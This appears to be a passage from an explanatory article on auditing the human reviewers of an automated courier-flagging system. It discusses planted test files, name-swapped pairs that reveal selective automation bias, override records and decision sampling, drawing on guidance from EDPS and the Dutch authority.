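Airports test luggage screeners by adding fictional weapons to some X-ray images and immediately telling the screeners whether they noticed them. The EDPS describes this as a way to keep people attentive when real threats are rare. The Dutch authority recommends a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives reviewers misleading data or results and checks whether they notice.

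The delivery firm could plant five files among the 100 each month, three with false flags and two with correct ones. Without the correct flags, a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score. Reviewing the extra files would take just under four hours a month. After a year, the reviewer would have seen 36 planted false flags. If they caught half, the share they catch in the long run would probably be between about 34% and 66%. That range is wide, but it would distinguish a careful reviewer from one who approves almost everything.

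A file planted to test reviewers must never affect a real courier's account, so the firm would have to invent the courier or disguise a closed case. Somebody, perhaps a worker representative, would also have to play the courier when reviewers call, as good ones do. Otherwise the test would reward reviewers who decide from the file alone.

Some of the planted files should be pairs that differ only in the courier's name. According to PPC Land, respondents to the Dutch consultation described "selective automation bias", in which reviewers follow the software for some groups of people and use their own judgement for others. Each reviewer should see only one file from a pair, or see the second file months after the first. The firm would need to combine results from many pairs before drawing conclusions, since two reviewers might disagree for reasons unrelated to the name.

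The firm should also record every decision, including what the reviewer opened, whom they contacted and why they made that decision. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding. Requiring written reasons for approvals too would remove this incentive. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can discourage reviewers from questioning the algorithm, so the firm should tell them that it plants test files, reads their records and uses the results for training.

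Override records can reveal a serious problem even without planted files. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses domestic violence risk, in 95% of cases, according to an external audit that EDPS cites. EDPS accepts that the police may have been right to trust the system. At the delivery firm, 95% agreement would mean five overrides a month, so at least 15 of the 20 innocent couriers would lose their accounts.

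To find that out, someone has to reinvestigate a sample of real decisions. EDPS gives 10% as an example, which here would mean ten a month, including both suspensions and reinstatements. If the reviewer had wrongly suspended ten couriers, a random 10% sample would include about one of them. The other nine would still have to rely on an appeal, which is why EDPS warns that sampling can miss harm to people whose cases aren't selected.

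If reviewers keep missing errors even with training and enough time and data, the firm should change the system, for example by raising the threshold, removing the position data or no longer using the score for suspensions. EDPS advises against deploying a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. It does not define "frequent", but the term probably covers software that is wrong about one in five of the couriers it flags. The delivery firm should therefore correct how the software handles GPS errors before asking anyone to review the results.
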